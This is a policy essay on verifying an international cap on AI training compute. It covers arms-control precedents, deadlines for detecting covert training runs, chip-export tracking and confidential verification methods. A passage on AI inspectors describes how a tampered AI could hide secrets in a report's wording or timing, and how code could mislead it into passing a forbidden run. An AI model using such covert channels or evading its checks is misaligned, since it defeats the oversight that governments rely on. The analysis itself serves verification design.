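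The press report *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* says Nitze told senators that no system could guarantee that the Soviet Union had not hidden some missiles. But he said the Soviets could keep a significant secret force only at great cost and risk, and that without test flights they would trust those missiles less each year. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the former CIA director William Colby agreed that the Soviet Union could hide several weapons, but not "an effective military force".

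The idea predates Nitze's definition. Congressional Research Service (1982) notes that experts avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied a certainty nobody could achieve. They asked instead whether verification was "adequate", and rated their confidence from very low to high. In 1992 Secretary of State James A. Baker III repeated Nitze's definition but also wanted inspectors to notice patterns of marginal violations, even if none posed an immediate risk. This would matter for a compute cap, since a government might test the inspectors with small breaches before attempting a large one. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a cheater cannot safely combine many doubtful cases into a serious violation.

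Applied to AI, Nitze's standard would let inspectors tolerate more error if the cap were far below the dangerous level. Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP but only runs above 10²⁶ are dangerous. Inspectors who could reliably detect only runs above 10²⁵ would miss many violations but still catch a dangerous run. This inference from the standard has a serious weakness, because nobody knows where the dangerous level is and better algorithms keep lowering it. Hidden missiles also became less reliable without test flights, whereas the operators of a covert data center could keep testing and improving their models indoors.

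Governments also disagree about how much doubt is acceptable. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they also gave inspectors a chance to spy. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported at the time that the United States had asked for 10 to 12 inspections, then 10, then seven, all within weeks.

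Science could not settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose there were 100 ambiguous tremors in a year, ten of them secret tests, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. Three visits would give a 27% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would give 53%. A government would still have to judge whether 53% is enough, and whether the extra assurance is worth letting in more foreign inspectors. The two sides never agreed on a number, although they had other differences too. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

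*Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter essay by nuclear experts Ankit Panda and James McKeon (2026), makes a broader version of this argument. They write that technology has limited nuclear verification, but that the main obstacles have been political, both at home and abroad. They expect the same for AI. They also observe that governments find it harder to dismiss worst-case scenarios when a technology is more consequential. American planners, for instance, never entirely stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. A government that thinks one hidden training run could decide the future may therefore tolerate less doubt about hidden training runs than about a few hidden missiles.

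Some objections to the remaining uncertainty will be insincere. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a study of Cold War negotiations, notes that the Reagan administration called a ban on anti-satellite weapons unverifiable, although one analysis found that many of the officials involved opposed any such ban. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to use any uncertainty to demand more assurance. More accurate sensors might satisfy a government that wants an agreement but worries about cheating, though probably not one that doesn't want an agreement, since it could always ask for a lower error rate.

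## How quickly must the information arrive?

A state that wants to sabotage a rival's AI project needs to know what the rival is doing now, and it has to act before training ends. Once the model is finished, the rival can store copies elsewhere, so destroying the data center no longer removes the model. An inspector checking a compute cap can often work from old records, because records read in March can still show that a run broke the cap in January. But a penalty in March does not undo the training, so inspectors also have a deadline if governments want to stop violations as well as punish them. This is why Nitze's standard for effective verification required detection in time to respond.

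### Why a late attack achieves less

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a connection of 100 gigabits a second could send it to another city in under three minutes. Developers save checkpoints during training, and Abecassis notes in the essay on MAIM for MIRI that they can return to the last good one after sabotage. If an attacker destroys the chips but not the checkpoints, the developer loses only the work since the last checkpoint and the ability to continue at the same speed.

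An attack therefore causes less delay the later it comes. In the earlier example, the state with 3 million chips needed 96 days for a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, and losing its twelve campuses made the work five times slower. Assuming that the checkpoints survived and the remaining chips worked together efficiently,

delay = 4 × days of work still to do

An attack on day 10 of the run would delay the model by 344 days, but an attack on day 80 would delay it by only 64. To cause the six-month delay that Delaney counts as success, the attacker would have to strike by about day 50. If its spies took a month to notice the run, its leaders would have less than three weeks to decide whether to attack.

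In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly, and both projects continued at a slower pace. Abecassis has not yet seen sabotage halt AI development in an exercise, but admits that the sample is small.

An attack after the rival has finished training a model could still help the attacker, because the model needs chips to run, and destroying most of them would leave the rival able to run fewer copies. But the attacker would then have to keep the rival from getting more chips, perhaps for years. Scher and colleagues see a similar problem for agreements. If someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when used, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which requires more invasive measures. Scher and colleagues want the halt to start before anyone trains such a model.

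With a site owner's cooperation, inspectors could make it harder to copy files out of a data center. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a "digital perimeter" around the site. In one version, equipment at the boundary uses keys from both governments to encrypt everything that leaves, so neither government can read a copied file alone. A late response would then be more useful, because the only readable copy might still be inside. But Harack and colleagues warn that an operator could hide data in digits that look like noise, such as the last digits of a timestamp. An attacker relying on spies would have no such perimeter.

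### Which facts go out of date

The location and hardness of a data center change slowly, if at all. The number of chips inside can change within months. xAI says it doubled its Colossus site from 100,000 to 200,000 chips in 92 days. The chips' job can change within hours, since an operator can switch from inference to training by loading different software. A target list could therefore give the correct locations for years but be out of date within a day about which sites matter.

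Inspectors can avoid some of this problem by making the operator commit to its records as it works. Harack and colleagues separate the process into four steps: the operator applies the rules, commits to a record of what it did, lets the inspector check the record, and faces enforcement if it cheated. Months could pass between the commitment and the check if the governments want to analyze sensitive records at a special facility, or can't check inference at scale as it happens.

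Inspectors generally want short gaps between checks, because cheating can continue until the next check. Operators may prefer longer gaps, which ease their security worries. But Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides might accept short gaps, since frequent checks can make cooperation more robust.

Old records are useful only if the operator committed to them at the time, because nobody can create a trustworthy record in March of what a chip did in January. The operator of a covert site makes no such commitments, so inspectors looking for one need current information almost as much as an attacker does. This comparison is an inference, as Harack and colleagues discuss only the inspector's side. Kimpson's sensor detected hidden training within about three seconds, but inspectors can attach it only to chips they have already found.

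### The clocks

The table compares how long the main events take. The times for installing chips, training and copying are calculated. The installation time is based on xAI's pace at Colossus and leaves out packing and transport.

| Event | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Building a large data center | Usually under 2 years; 122 days for the first stage of Colossus, according to xAI |
| Installing 30,000 chips in a finished building | 4 weeks |
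| Repeating Grok 4's training run on 100,000 H100s | 4 months |
| Training with 10²⁶ FLOP at the 30,000-chip covert site | 96 days |
| Getting a new image from the free Sentinel-2 satellites | 5 days, in clear weather |
| Giving notice of a nuclear inspection under the Model Additional Protocol | 24 hours, or 2 hours for some visits |
| Copying a trillion-weight model over a fast connection | Under 3 minutes |

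Satellites pass often enough to follow construction. Even Colossus, which xAI put in an existing factory building, took long enough to build for Sentinel-2 to pass about 24 times. Sentinel-2's free images have pixels 10 meters across, but an analyst who sees something odd can often get a sharper commercial image within a day or so. More frequent images would not reveal when a site switched from serving customers to training.

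Nuclear inspectors can give so little notice because governments have already agreed to let them in. No such agreement exists for AI. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council approves challenge inspections. The Council initially consists of the United States and China, and it can act only by consensus. Read on its own, that rule would let either government delay an inspection of its own sites, for example by arguing about it until a hidden 96-day run had finished. The draft allows faster action on technical rules, since the head of its technical body can immediately change the training limits for up to thirty days if inaction would be a security risk.

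### Stopping a 96-day run

To stop a violation, governments need

time to notice + time to confirm + time to respond < time to finish the violation

Suppose inspectors compare chip records every month and discover that 30,000 chips are missing. They take another month to find the covert site and a week to arrange a visit, and the governments take three weeks to agree on a response and carry it out. If the run started just after the previous comparison, the response would be complete 88 days into the run, eight days before it finished. If inspectors compared the records only every three months, the response could come 52 days too late, on day 148. These durations are invented, and a month to find a hidden site is optimistic.

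The inspectors could gain time by watching for earlier steps. Before the state can train anything, it has to install the chips, and installation might take four weeks. If inspectors noticed the chips were missing as soon as they left a factory or declared site, they would have about 124 days instead of 96. They might gain several more months if they noticed the state preparing the building. An attacker could use the same early signs, but without the chip records it would usually have to rely on satellites or spies.

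The 96 days will also shrink if the governments care more about a model's capabilities than about the exact number of FLOP. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the covert site could train an equally capable model in 32 days after one year and 11 days after two. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. Another such advance would cut 96 days to about 13, perhaps with little warning.

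Governments could instead make violations take longer. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state with a large stock of chips might break the agreement and build superintelligence quickly, leaving others little time to intervene. If governments dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The draft treaty leaves both in place, so it depends on inspectors noticing a violation quickly.

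### How the nuclear agency sets its schedule

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, has a similar problem with nuclear material. Its 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb:

| Material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Unirradiated compounds of these materials, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks |
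| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, or thorium | 3 to 12 months |

The estimates assume that the state has already built the necessary factories, tested the process and made the other parts of the bomb. They exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon. The IAEA uses these estimates in its standard criteria for how often to inspect, so inspectors check material more often if a state could turn it into a weapon sooner. The agency's 2001 glossary set targets of one month for detecting a diversion of unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium.

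The IAEA's current timeliness goal is to carry out the regular checks needed to conclude that nobody abruptly diverted a "significant quantity" (8 kilograms for plutonium) from a facility during the year. The IAEA also looks for protracted diversion, in which a state takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity. It now writes individual plans for many states, and can inspect some facilities less often if it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity anywhere in the country.

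An AI inspector could similarly base its schedule on how quickly a group of chips could break the cap. The covert site would need 96 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, about as long as a state would need to convert irradiated fuel. One of the invented state's campuses, with 200,000 chips, would need about two weeks, which is within the range for plutonium oxide. The same campus could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three and a half hours.

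But periodic visits are much less useful for chips than for plutonium. Plutonium that a state diverts is still missing when inspectors next count it, whereas a data center's chips are all still there after a forbidden run, so counting them would not reveal the run. According to NEI Magazine, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2024, an average of roughly one per location every five months. A campus that inspectors visited that often could finish about ten forbidden runs between visits. Inspectors would need records of what the chips did every day in between.

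The IAEA's reason for relaxing some inspections also does not apply well to AI. A state that diverts irradiated fuel still has to process it, so inspectors who are confident that the state has no secret processing plants can worry less about the fuel. A data center, however, can break a compute cap without a second facility.

### How fast could automated AI research move?

So far these deadlines have come from the speed of chips. An intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research, might leave much less time. Abecassis argues that it could move too quickly for a rival to identify it and respond. The legitimate use of AI to write software is very close to its use in automated research, so a government that waited for the shift from one to the other would have almost no margin for error. Hendrycks and Khoja describe Abecassis's scenario as a recursion lasting "days to weeks",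 although Abecassis's essay gives no figure. They answer that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt it.

The two sides may be closer than this suggests. Abecassis also coauthored the draft treaty paper, which says that AI systems doing AI research might produce substantially superhuman AI "in months or a few years". They may disagree mostly about how much of that time a foreign government could use. The 88-day response in the earlier example is fast enough if the recursion takes a year, but too slow if the recursion takes six months and the rival notices only after four, with two months left.

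Noticing could take that long because there may be no obvious moment when people stop directing the research. Abecassis expects AI to speed researchers up smoothly, which would let a state approach the red line in steps so small that none seems to justify an attack.

### What happened at Anthropic in 2026

Recent measurements support that part of Abecassis's argument. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It had internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and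 found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 times if METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

If the pace really has doubled, AI may be speeding up the researchers themselves much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) A model's capability depends on both training compute and better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, the methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods also takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. In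 a simple model that gives these equal weight,

speedup in researchers' work = (speedup in finding better methods)²

which gives a factor of about four to nine. Cotra raises this to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelve. If the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the equal weighting.

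The measurements make it hard to argue that AI research will speed up only after full automation. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility of a speedup before then. But the measurements cannot show how long a recursion would take, because people still directed the research that METR studied. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes economic models in which automation compresses many years of progress into months, and notes that significant disagreement remains. Even a year-long recursion could be hard to stop if most of the gain came in the last few weeks.

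The assessment also shows how long outsiders can take to learn what is happening. METR's work took 11 weeks with the company's cooperation, which would use up 77 of the 96 days in the covert run. A second paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), concluded on November 5 that Anthropic's models of July 15, 113 days earlier, had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, so the delay probably did little harm, but a government relying on similar evidence to stop a dangerous project could easily have been too late.

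A foreign government would usually know less than METR did, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump and otherwise steady progress, while the internal models showed a clear acceleration. Spies might obtain the missing data, but METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The problem may get worse, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

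Governments could respond by preparing to act within days, but they would then have less time to rule out false alarms. Abecassis would instead draw the red line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja also accept that earlier red lines might be necessary if a recursion proved too close to superintelligence. Chips and buildings take months or years to put in place, so both attackers and inspectors would have more time. But governments would have to restrict some sites before anyone misused them, and Abecassis accepts that this would delay some of AI's other benefits.

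## Who holds the information, and what does handing it over reveal?

A state planning sabotage can collect most of what it needs without its rival's permission and keep what it learns secret. An inspector depends on records that belong to chip makers, cloud companies, AI developers and the inspected state, and must be able to convince others that those records are true. Handing over these records can also help an attacker, though some facts help far more than others.

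### Who has which facts

The table is inferred from the methods described so far. The first three facts matter most to an attacker, and the rest to an inspector.

| Fact | Who holds it | How an outsider can get it | Can a government show it publicly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of a large site | The owner, and anyone with satellite images | Images, permits and news reports | Yes |
| Which project uses the site | The developer and its cloud company | Spying or a declaration | Rarely, if it came from a spy |
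| Weak points in the site's networks | The operator, if it knows of them | Spying | No, because the operator would fix them |
| Chips made and sold | Chip makers and their suppliers | Company records and factory inspections | Totals, but probably not customer lists |
| Chips at a declared site | The owner | A declaration and a count on site | Yes, if the owner agrees |
| What those chips computed | The operator and the developer | Usage accounting, with the operator's help | Only as a summary or a verdict |
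| Chips at a covert site | The state and the people who work there | Spies, whistleblowers and gaps in chip records | Often not without exposing a source |

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that one unknown software flaw in iPhones or in Slack, a workplace messaging app, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. If they are right, a government could learn what a project is for by reading its staff's messages, and would only have to convince its own leaders that the messages were real.

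An inspector usually has to convince more people. Baker and colleagues consider six sources of evidence, including intelligence work. They note that a state may be able to do intelligence work alone, but that third parties would find the results harder to check. An accused government could call a spy's report a forgery, and the accuser might be unable to answer without exposing the spy. The other five sources are security features in chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblower programs and staff interviews. The first three need the help of a chip maker or an operator, and interviews need a government that lets its people talk.

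A government can withhold that help, but its refusal is evidence. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusing to cooperate a violation, as nuclear agreements do. Everyone can see when a government turns inspectors away, and proving it doesn't require anyone to reveal a secret.

Cloud companies could do some of the checking. The United Nations science brief describes a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company confirms the notice before it provides the chips. The brief calls this technically feasible. It would work best when the developer rents its chips and the government isn't helping the cloud company cheat. A developer could also avoid the check by renting chips in a country outside the system.

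Employees may know things that aren't in company records. Rocco reports in *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act* that the US Senate has unanimously passed a bill to reward and protect people who report illegal chip exports. A similar program could help enforce a compute cap. But an engineer who reports a secret data center to a foreign government may look like a spy at home, so an agreement would have to specify who can receive such reports.

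### American records and Chinese records

The American government can demand sales records from Nvidia, but it has no such power over Huawei. How much this matters depends on where China gets its computing power. In the ChinaTalk estimates described earlier, about half comes from chips that Chinese companies bought legally from abroad or use remotely in other countries. American officials could probably trace many of those through suppliers and cloud companies. Chinese-made chips account for about a third, and the records of their production are in China. The remaining sixth comes from smuggled chips, and any records the dealers kept are likely to be false.

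The part of China's computing power outside American reach could grow. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China is pursuing every layer of AI development, from chips to applications. American export bans may speed this up, since a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has more reason to buy from Huawei. A ban can therefore reduce China's computing power but make what remains harder for the United States to count.

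China has a similar problem. Nvidia's published accounts show its revenue but not where each chip went, and China cannot order the company to disclose more. Chinese analysts can learn a lot about American data centers from public permits and satellite images, but not which chips are inside or how many. Under a cap, each government would have to rely on production and sales records that the other could falsify.

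Even the American records are incomplete. Nvidia knows who it sold most of its chips to, but it often doesn't know whether those buyers moved or resold them, as its long search for Megaspeed's chips showed. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a former Heritage Foundation analyst exaggerates this gap by writing of advanced AI chips that "we have no idea where they go".

### The rules on where chips go

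The United States is now trying to close that gap. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, finds that as of July 2026 the agency responsible for enforcement, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, was struggling with a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, but even that would not fully meet its needs. Avellar therefore favors checks that exporters or independent auditors can carry out, although no system for accrediting such auditors exists yet.

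An auditor can visit a site or ask its staff to walk through it with a video camera. Visits are expensive, and a smuggler could fake the video with AI. Timing a chip's reply to a signal, as described earlier, is cheaper. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so

greatest possible distance = reply time × 200,000 km per second ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometers away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds. The smuggler can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the reply arrive much sooner. The auditor should allow for radio links, which could be up to 50% faster than fiber. Avellar notes that the method provides little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse and haven't been switched on.

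On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had announced a rule on remote access, because Chinese companies could avoid export restrictions by renting chips in third countries.

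Congress may soon require exported AI chips to be tracked. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department set rules for tracking advanced AI chips after export, either by location or through inventory monitoring, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. On December 3, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add the act to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the text released on December 8 includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The bill would also make the department require licenses for remote access to AI chips. The House had not yet voted when the text was released.

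The Commerce Department would have considerable freedom in how it applied the Chip Security Act. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Laiba Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, quotes a version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" and let it choose among several kinds, such as signals from the chip or periodic audits. Rehman objects that the text doesn't require surprise inspections, so a smuggler might have time to move chips back before the auditors arrived.

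The industry has disagreed about whether tracking would work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who supports the act, says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could do it. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Dorsey mentions that someone has already demonstrated the timing method on H100s, so it is hard to believe that tracking is completely infeasible.

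Security is a more serious objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that built-in location checks could give attackers a way into the systems that use the chips. Supporters answer in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the act forbids kill switches. But the clause they quote says only that the act may not be read as requiring features that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", so a manufacturer could still add one. A flaw in a feature that every chip must carry would be very useful to a state planning sabotage.

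For a compute cap, these rules would mainly serve to test the tools. Avellar suggests the same methods could later help monitor international agreements. But the act covers chips that leave the United States, so it would provide no count of chips in American data centers or chips Huawei makes. The results would also go to the American government, and China would have little reason to trust them.

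### Why arms control is rare

A government can refuse inspections even if it intends to comply. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why with a model that Daley applies to AI. Each side needs to see enough to judge whether the other is keeping an agreement, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a later crisis or war. The United States reportedly exploited United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq in this way. If the inspector needs more access than the inspected state can safely give, there is no agreement, even if both would benefit from one.

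A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose a state values an agreement at 10 points, cheating successfully at 30, and getting caught at −20. If inspectors would catch a violation with probability *d*, then

average value of cheating = 30(1 − *d*) − 20*d* = 30 − 50*d*

Cheating stops being worthwhile when this falls to 10, at *d* = 40%, so the inspectors need enough access to have at least a 40% chance of catching a violation.

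Suppose the same access exposes the inspected state to attack, which reduces its payoff by 20*d* points whether or not it cheats. The agreement is then worth 10 − 20*d* points to an honest state, so the state will accept access that gives a detection chance of up to 50%. Any chance between 40% and 50% suits both sides. If exposure reduced the payoff by 40*d* points instead, the honest state would accept at most 25%. That is below the 40% minimum, so no level of access would work, although both states would still prefer an agreement to none.

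Governments could save the agreement by accepting a lower chance of detecting violations and imposing harsher penalties, or by checking compliance in a way that reveals less information. Most research on confidential verification takes the second approach. How much it can help depends on which facts an attacker could use.

### What each fact is worth to an attacker

Declaring a site's address can help an attacker a lot, unless the attacker already knows it. The invented state with 3 million chips would lose little by declaring its twelve campuses, because satellites can already see them. But it also has 570,000 chips at smaller sites, and if it lost only the campuses, it could still complete a run of 10²⁸ FLOP in 480 days. If it declared the smaller sites too, an attacker could destroy everything except the covert site, and the same run would take about 26 years. The addresses an inspector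 most needs to ask for are therefore the ones an attacker is least likely to know.

A record of which jobs run at which site could be even more useful to an attacker, because it would show which of several similar campuses was training the feared model, and perhaps how close the run was to finishing. An inspector needs this information to check a cap on training runs, but can wait until the run ends if the operator has committed to its records.

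Inspectors on site could also learn where the power lines enter, how the cooling works and which doors the guards watch. Their equipment may create new weaknesses. A sensor around a cable only measures current, but a badly designed network tap might give an intruder a way in. This is one reason Baker and colleagues want both sides to examine such devices thoroughly.

A model's code, data and weights are more useful to a rival that wants to steal the model than to one that wants to bomb data centers. A rival that copied them might catch up without attacking anything. A leading developer could therefore object to inspections even if its data centers were invulnerable.

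A signed total of FLOP reveals much less. If a state reported that all its declared sites had performed 10²⁶ operations in a month, a rival could calculate that the state had about 96,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% utilization. The rival would not learn what the chips had done or where they were, which it would need to know to target them with missiles. Monthly totals would also give the rival useful intelligence about how fast the stock was growing, and a sudden jump might draw a spy's attention.

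The total is less useful to an inspector than the facts that are more dangerous to reveal. It could help confirm a limit on a country's total computing, but it would not show whether any single training run had exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP or whether the state had left out a site. According to the United Nations brief, even location and computing capacity could reveal other strategic information. Anyone designing an agreement has to keep what the inspector needs from such records and leave out the rest.

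### Giving a region instead of an address

The timing method can show which region a chip is in without giving an address. A circle with a 500-kilometer radius covers about 785,000 square kilometers, more than the area of Texas, so knowing that a chip is inside one is little help in planning a strike. CAIS Action Fund argues that such location checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance.

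How precisely a chip can be located depends on who chooses the servers. If a reply took half a millisecond, the chip would have to be within 50 kilometers of the server, and replies to several nearby servers could narrow the area further. An agreement could limit how close the servers may be. But even an innocent purpose can require precision. A 500-kilometer circle around Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, so it may not show which country the chip is in.

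Inspectors also need the addresses of the sites they visit. A state could give them a hash of every address and reveal only the few addresses that inspectors chose at random. It would have to add a secret random number to each address before hashing it, because otherwise a rival could hash every plausible address and look for matches. If inspectors found a site by other means, they could demand the matching entry, and the state could not invent one afterward. This method adapts the hashing used in usage accounting, and nobody has shown that governments would accept it. It would still reveal the number of sites and, over the years, the addresses of those visited.

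### Answering only yes or no

An inspector may only need to know whether a rule was kept. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post by Amodo, uses the term "structured transparency" for an approach in which the parties agree on a few claims that outsiders can check, and withhold the weights, training data, customer data and unrelated details of the site.

Confidential computing is one way to do this. Both sides read and approve a program, then run it inside a protected part of a chip. The developer supplies its model and the inspector supplies its test, and each sees only the result. Recent chips already have this feature. According to the United Nations brief, it is probably not secure against everything a state could do. That matters because the opponent in an arms agreement is a state. Cryptographic proofs do not rely on a protected chip in the same way. In *Safety of AI needs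 proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University, Dong writes that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. As with FlashProve, this does not yet prove that nothing else happened.

A series of yes-or-no answers can reveal a great deal, even if each one reveals very little. If an inspector could ask whether a state had more than 1.5 million chips, then, depending on the answer, more than 750,000 or 2.25 million, and so on, ten answers would narrow a range of 3 million chips to about 3,000. So the parties would have to fix the questions in advance. They would also need a rule for handling a "no", because the accused state will want to know why it failed, and a useful explanation may contain the secrets the method was meant to protect.

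### AI inspectors that forget

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using AI systems as inspectors, an idea they call "speculative but increasingly plausible". An AI could read code and commands at the site and report only whether the facility was creating new destabilizing models. The site owner could delete the AI afterward, whereas a human inspector would still remember any secret design they had seen. MIRI also thinks AI could classify what chips are doing without leaking sensitive data, given the right capabilities and tools.

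Deleting the AI would also require proof. One known technique is to fill its computer's entire memory with random data, then have the computer return all of it. If it can return every bit, it has no room left for any earlier data. This works only if the computer has no hidden memory, so both sides would have to examine the hardware. They could also destroy the computer, which is crude but easier to understand.

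The AI might leak secrets before it is deleted. Someone who had tampered with it could make it hide information in the wording of a long report, which is a good reason to limit the report to one word. Even then, the timing of the answer could carry a little information. The inspected state might also write code that misleads the AI into passing a forbidden run. Each government would therefore want to test the AI, but letting both study it closely would also help a government that wanted to cheat find the AI's weaknesses.

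A memory wipe also makes disputes harder to settle. If the AI reports a violation and the state denies it, no inspector is left to question. The operator could keep its original records, with their hashes, so that a second AI could repeat the inspection. That would preserve the evidence without moving it to another country, but the operator would have to keep very sensitive files safe, perhaps for years.

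### Sharing an inspector or a building

Daley suggests a technical secretariat that both governments control. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could secretly alter. The secretariat would receive only specified parts of those records and compare them with chip inventories. If the two didn't match, it would ask for limited access to the site. The governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

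This would keep most raw records away from rival intelligence agencies, but it would collect valuable secrets in one place, so a spy on the staff could do more damage than one at an ordinary company. Joint control may also let one side delay an investigation, as the consensus rule in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could.

The most sensitive checks could take place in a neutral data center, which the United Nations brief describes as one that the parties build and guard together. Each could watch for tampering by the other. But the data must still be moved there, and operators may refuse to let weights leave their buildings, even encrypted.

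Experts disagree widely about how soon any of this could work. The United Nations brief reports estimates for verification hardware ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Even assuming pessimistic technical and political conditions, Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. The two assessments are compatible because Harack and colleagues do not rely only on new hardware, and some of the agreements they study would need no more than existing chips.

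### What American and Chinese researchers propose together

Each government may suspect the other of building a hidden weakness into chips and inspection devices, and secrecy alone can't solve that problem. If an American company made every sensor, China could not easily rule out such a weakness. The United Nations brief recommends that several countries audit the hardware and software.

In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. The researchers want governments to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, and they describe three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Judging by the names, an auditor's visit would belong to the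 first, a cryptographic proof to the second and a sensor in a data center to the third.

They present this as preparation for more capable AI and acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. Joint research could be useful even before the governments agree on a limit. A sensor that engineers from both countries had tried to break would be more convincing than one that either country had designed alone, and testing it on a small experimental cluster would not expose any frontier project. But the engineers would also learn how to defeat it, so it would have to work even against an opponent who knows how it is built.

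Official cooperation has not gone nearly this far. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition over chips and military uses makes any such discussion vulnerable to worries about access, verification and intent. A compute cap would not let each government choose what to disclose, as a channel for reporting incidents does.

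### How better analysis can make an agreement harder

Daley mainly argues that these difficulties can make one another worse. More assurance may require more disclosure, but limiting disclosure leaves more doubt, which domestic opponents can use to demand still more assurance. Better AI analysis doesn't necessarily solve this, because it makes violations easier to detect but also lets a rival infer more about other things.

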